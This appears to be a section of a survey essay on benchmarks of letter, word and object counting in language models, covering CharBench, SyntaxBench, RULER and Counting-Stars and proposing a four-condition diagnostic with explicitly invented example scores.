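LMentry is a set of 25 language tasks that are trivial for people. *Multi-LMentry* (Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds it in nine languages. Some questions are about letters, such as what the last letter of "piano" is, or whether "city" or "drink" has more letters. None of them requires a number as the answer. To compare two words, a model needs only their lengths, so it could succeed without knowing which letters they contain.

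The best of the 18 models tested, Microsoft's Phi-4, answered 89.2% of the English questions correctly across all tasks. The five hardest tasks included writing a word that ends with a given letter and writing a sentence that ends with a given word. Since the second task doesn't depend on access to letters, the models may have struggled with both because they are bad at planning an ending.

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) pairs letter tasks with the same tasks for whole words. In one pair of examples, reprinted in *StochasTok*, the model must delete every "e" from "there" and every "the" from "the sky is blue". The word version shows whether the model understands the instruction. Most models could spell words but did much worse at saying whether a word contained a given letter. Cohere's Command R+ was 72.8 percentage points worse at inserting letters than at inserting words. CUTE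 tests both access to letters and the ability to use them, but it has no counting questions.

*CharBench* tests counting. Its words have 4 to 10 characters, and the model must reply with only a number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and the average for seven models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Question | Example | Answer | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a letter | "s" in "mississippi" | 4 | 89.5 | 77.3 |
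| Number of distinct letters | "balloon" | 5 | 65.5 | 48.0 |
| Position of the first copy, starting from 0 | "e" in "cheese" | 2 | 64.7 | 43.6 |
| Position of the last copy, starting from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon" | 7 | 63.1 | 32.4 |

On questions about how many copies of a letter a word contains, the number of tokens in the word had almost no correlation with correct answers (−0.05 on average). On questions about a letter's position, GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a long token, with correlations of about −0.25. The study did not calculate the correlation with token length for the counting questions, so long tokens may also make copies of a letter harder to count.

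The newest letter test, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026), covers eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In its character-counting task, models had to find the length of a string. With four worked examples in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was right 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 95.8% at 27 billion. Checking whether a word contains a letter was hard for the models in CUTE but is now nearly solved, with DeepSeek-R1 32B scoring 99.4%.

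Larni and colleagues also compared English words with random strings of the same length. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Tokenizers cut random strings into pieces of 1.9 characters on average, compared with 3.2 for English words. Google's Gemma 4 31B counted 11 characters in the 10-character word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared". These results are fairly good evidence that longer tokens make lengths harder to count.

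Another of their results is weaker evidence. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more, but words with more tokens are also longer. At the average rates, six tokens hold about 19 letters of English and only 11 of a random string, so we would expect models to do better on random strings with the same number of tokens, as they did.

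These scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 count letters, because CharBench tested old models and SyntaxBench tested small or medium-sized ones.

### Tests of objects, words and records

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when researchers selected them. One of the tasks, object counting, has 250 questions according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A question might list four carrots, a yam and three chairs, and the model has to give the number of vegetables. To do this, it must know which items are vegetables and add small numbers visible in the text.

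Some models find the right objects and then add them up incorrectly. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reproduces an answer in which GPT-4o listed four carrots, three cauliflowers and seven single vegetables, which makes 14, but gave the total as 15. OpenAI's o1-preview listed objects that add up to 15 but answered 14.

Such errors are now too rare for the benchmark to distinguish leading models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that the latest models had scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard overall, and that developers were dropping it from their reports. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) made object counting harder by using 10 to 50 objects.

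*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for long texts, includes two word-frequency tasks. In the usual version of the first, ten words appear 30 times each, all the others appear three times each, and the model has to name the ten. A rough estimate of frequency is enough, since the common words appear ten times as often as the others. The kind of average that attention computes already contains this information.

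In the second task, the frequency of each made-up word is inversely proportional to the square of its rank. A row of dots replaces the most common word, and the model has to name the next three. The hardest step is telling the fourth most common word from the fifth, which make up about 3.8% and 2.4% of the text. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) made the first task harder by making the common words appear 20 times and the others 10 times. Telling 20 from 10 still does not require an exact count, as telling 20 from 19 would.

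Many failures on these tasks are not counting errors. In the first task, with texts of 128,000 tokens, the open Chinese model Yi-34B copied over 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt. Mistral 7B sometimes answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but not in the list.

The best model in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, already averaged 95.9% over RULER's 13 tasks at 64,000 tokens. Researchers now also train models on such tasks. For example, *Learning how to Forget* (2026) used RULER's generator for both training and test data. A high score after such training could reflect practice with the format.

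In *Counting-Stars*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2024) scattered 32 sentences through texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each sentence gives the number of stars a little penguin had counted. The model has to list the 32 numbers, and the prompt includes the words "the summation is not required". Despite its name, the benchmark tests retrieval. In the main English version, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 83% of the numbers and GPT-4 Turbo found 72%.

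Song and colleagues originally planned to ask for the total, but models usually got it wrong. Some missed sentences, some found them but could not remember them all, and some made addition errors. Leaving out the total made the scores easier to interpret, but the task no longer required counting.

### What each test requires

The table includes two list tests from earlier sections for comparison. It marks letters as "not needed" where a model can treat each word or symbol as a unit.

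| Test | Unit counted | Are letters hidden? | Range of counts | Reasoning or tools | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-LMentry, longer word | Letters, for comparison only | Yes, but lengths are enough | No number required | Free-form answer | Unknown token lengths |
| CUTE, letter tasks | None | Yes | None | Worked examples | Missing letters, or inability to use them |
| CharBench, copies of a letter | One letter in a word | Yes | Up to 10, usually very low | Neither | Missing letters, faulty addition or faulty readout |
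| SyntaxBench, string length | Characters | Yes, but lengths are enough | Length of a word | Reasoning on or off | Unknown token lengths, faulty addition or faulty readout |
| BIG-Bench Hard, object counting | Objects of one kind | Not needed | Low | Written sums common | Wrong category or faulty addition |
| RULER, common words | Repetitions of a word | Not needed | 30 against 3 | Neither | Poor estimate, copying or a stock answer |
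| Counting-Stars | None | Not needed | None | Neither | Missed sentences |
| Ait Hou and colleagues, list cardinality | Items in a list | Not needed | 3 to 15 | Neither, in the main test | Faulty addition or faulty readout |
| *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* | Copies of one item | Not needed | 1 to over 600 | Reasoning on or off, no tools | Lost place, faulty addition or faulty readout |

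Most of these tests would be easy for a model that could run code. Each CharBench question, for instance, corresponds to a simple Python function. The score would then measure coding and copying more than counting.

### Small counts reward guessing

A letter rarely occurs more than three times in an English word, so a model can score well by always giving the same low number. In Xu and Ma's letter test, always answering "1" would have been right at least 78% of the time. One way to allow for this is to measure how far a model gets from that baseline towards a perfect score:

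(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

GPT-4o's 82.4% in that test then becomes 20% at most.

CharBench shows signs of the same problem. Mistral 7B counted the occurrences of a letter correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, but it did worse on the other three tasks. Mistral was right more often when the true count was low (the correlation between correctness and true count was −0.53). A model that usually answers "1" would produce this pattern.

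Other habits can also help a model answer correctly. Llama 3.1 405B counted distinct letters much better in words with few repeats. We would expect this if it often gave the word's length instead, which is the right answer when no letter repeats.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. In SyntaxBench, Qwen3.5 2B correctly identified 43.0% of English palindromes and 96.5% of non-palindromes. The average, 69.8%, does not show the model's strong tendency to answer "no".

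Small counts also require little addition, and none if every copy of the letter is in one token. A better test would cover a wider range of counts, with the same number of questions for each. Few English words have five or more copies of a letter, so the test would need invented words or random strings.

### A diagnostic with four conditions

Asking for the same count in several forms is one way to locate a failure. The word "whippersnapper", for example, has four p's among its 14 letters.

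| Condition | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Intact word | Count the p's in "whippersnapper" |
| Separated letters | Count the p's in "w, h, i, p, p, e, r, s, n, a, p, p, e, r" |
| Whole words | Count "apple" in a list of 14 common words, with "apple" wherever the original has a "p" |
| Spelling | Write "whippersnapper" letter by letter |

The list of words has as many items as there are separated letters, with the targets in the same places. In the first three conditions, the model replies with only a number. Suppose the full test has many such words and the answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common, so guessing scores 25%. The following scores, in percent, are invented.

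| Model | Intact word | Separated letters | Whole words | Spelling | Typical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 92 | 94 | 30 | Mostly too low |
| B | 38 | 93 | 95 | 96 | Mostly too low |
| C | 45 | 52 | 55 | 97 | Off by one, more often at high counts |
| D | 30 | 31 | 33 | 97 | "3", whatever the count |

Model A lacks access to letters. It can add up units and give the total when they are visible, but it can neither spell an intact word nor count its letters.

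Model B can spell the words, so it has learned their letters, but it cannot use them all at once to count. Asking for the spelling before the count should help B much more than A.

C and D do badly even when every unit is visible, so hidden letters cannot be their main problem. C's answers stay close to the true count but become less accurate as that count rises, which suggests faulty addition. D always answers "3", which suggests faulty readout, but a model that never formed a count might also give that answer by default. These scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

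Rewording the question is a useful further check on D, because a fixed answer might depend on the wording. When Ait Hou and colleagues rephrased the question, the models they tested kept giving their characteristic wrong answers. Qwen and Gemma also did so when the question presented the count as an argument for a software tool.

Real models will often have mixed results. If a model scored 40% on intact words, 70% on separated letters and 72% on whole words, hidden letters might account for roughly 30 points of the 60-point shortfall on intact words, and the later steps for most of the rest.

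### Separators are not neutral

That estimate of 30 points assumes that the commas only make the letters visible, but they have other effects. *CharBench* avoids separators for this reason, arguing that they add noise, lengthen the input and produce text unlike what the model saw in training.

Separators can also help or hinder counting itself, as in the experiments on lists. The commas in "w, h, i, p, p" might therefore improve the counting as well as reveal the letters.

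The diagnostic should therefore use the same separator for the letters and the whole words, and repeat both conditions with several separators. A model that scores 90% with commas and 50% with vertical bars has a problem with the format, which a test with only one separator would miss.

The alternatives to separators also have drawbacks. Random strings, as in SyntaxBench, are split into shorter tokens without separators, but they are also unfamiliar to the model. The whole-word tasks in CUTE don't need separators either, but sentences differ from words in more ways than the size of their units.

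### Is letter counting only a tokenizer problem?

Models often miscount even when each unit has its own token, so tokenization is not the only cause of letter-counting errors. Several models miscount lists of ten identical words, and separating the letters of a word does not reliably help a model that has to answer immediately.

Two results count against the opposing view that letter counting reveals a general weakness at counting and that tokenization hardly matters. If that view were right, strings of the same length would be equally hard however the tokenizer split them, but the results for random strings in SyntaxBench suggest they are not. A model also improved when researchers built spelling into its embeddings.

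The word "general" is also too strong, because models seem to learn different letter-level tasks separately. In SyntaxBench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the correct edit distance (the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another) 89.0% of the time. No other model exceeded 43%, although several were larger and almost perfect at detecting letters.

A low letter score is also a poor guide to mathematical ability. In Xu and Ma's tests, Phi 3 solved 82.2% of a set of school maths problems but answered 39.0% of the letter questions correctly. InternLM 2, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, solved fewer of the maths problems (67.9%) but answered more of the letter questions correctly (60.8%).

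Models that share a weakness should fail on the same words, but the overlap between their errors also depends on how often each model is wrong. CharBench reports almost no overlap between models' errors when they count copies of a letter and a lot of overlap when they give the position of the last copy. Much of this difference follows from the error rates. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 were wrong on 17% and 21% of the letter-counting questions. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 11% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. For the last position, where they were wrong on 73% and 79%, the figure would be 61%.

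Letter counting therefore tests both access to letters and the ability to count, and how much each matters differs between models. The tokenizer explanation would be nearly right for a model like A in the diagnostic but mostly wrong for one like C.

### What internal evidence adds

Probing a model's internal layers can reveal information about letters that its test score doesn't reflect. Datta and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that scored near chance on letter tasks, which would normally suggest that it lacked this information, but their probes found much of it in the model's early layers.

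The same internal vectors can also lead to very different scores. Garcia retrained nine digit rows and changed nothing before the output step, but a benchmark would record the result as a large gain in counting ability.

For model D, the most useful experiment would be to change the count inside the model. If researchers replaced an internal 3 with a 5 and the model still answered "3", the count would not be reaching the output. If they could find no count to replace, the problem would more likely be addition. A probe alone would not be enough, because it might be detecting length. The model might also be using length when it answers correctly on lists of identical items, so a benchmark should include mixed lists too.

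### Line-breaking and explicit counting

A model can break lines well with a count that is too imprecise for an explicit question. Suppose its estimate of a line's length has a typical error of 5 characters, like the early estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. If 20 characters remain and the next word needs 10, the model will correctly keep the word on the line about 98% of the time. Asked for the exact number of characters in the line, it would be right only about 8% of the time. (Haiku's later layers sharpen the estimate, so its own figures should be better.)

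Line-breaking also never requires the model to state the total, which is where several models seem to fail. Ordinary text contains many line breaks to learn from.

The hardest task in SyntaxBench requires exact character counts. The model receives a document (the English ones average 2,128 characters) and has to return the text between two character positions. An error of one character makes the answer wrong. Given four worked examples, the best model, gpt-oss-20b, was right on 6.75% of the documents, and no other model exceeded 0.5%.

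Those models were not tested on line-breaking, so the low scores do not show that they would do it badly. A direct comparison would have one model continue a text with lines of fixed width and then output the length of each line it wrote.
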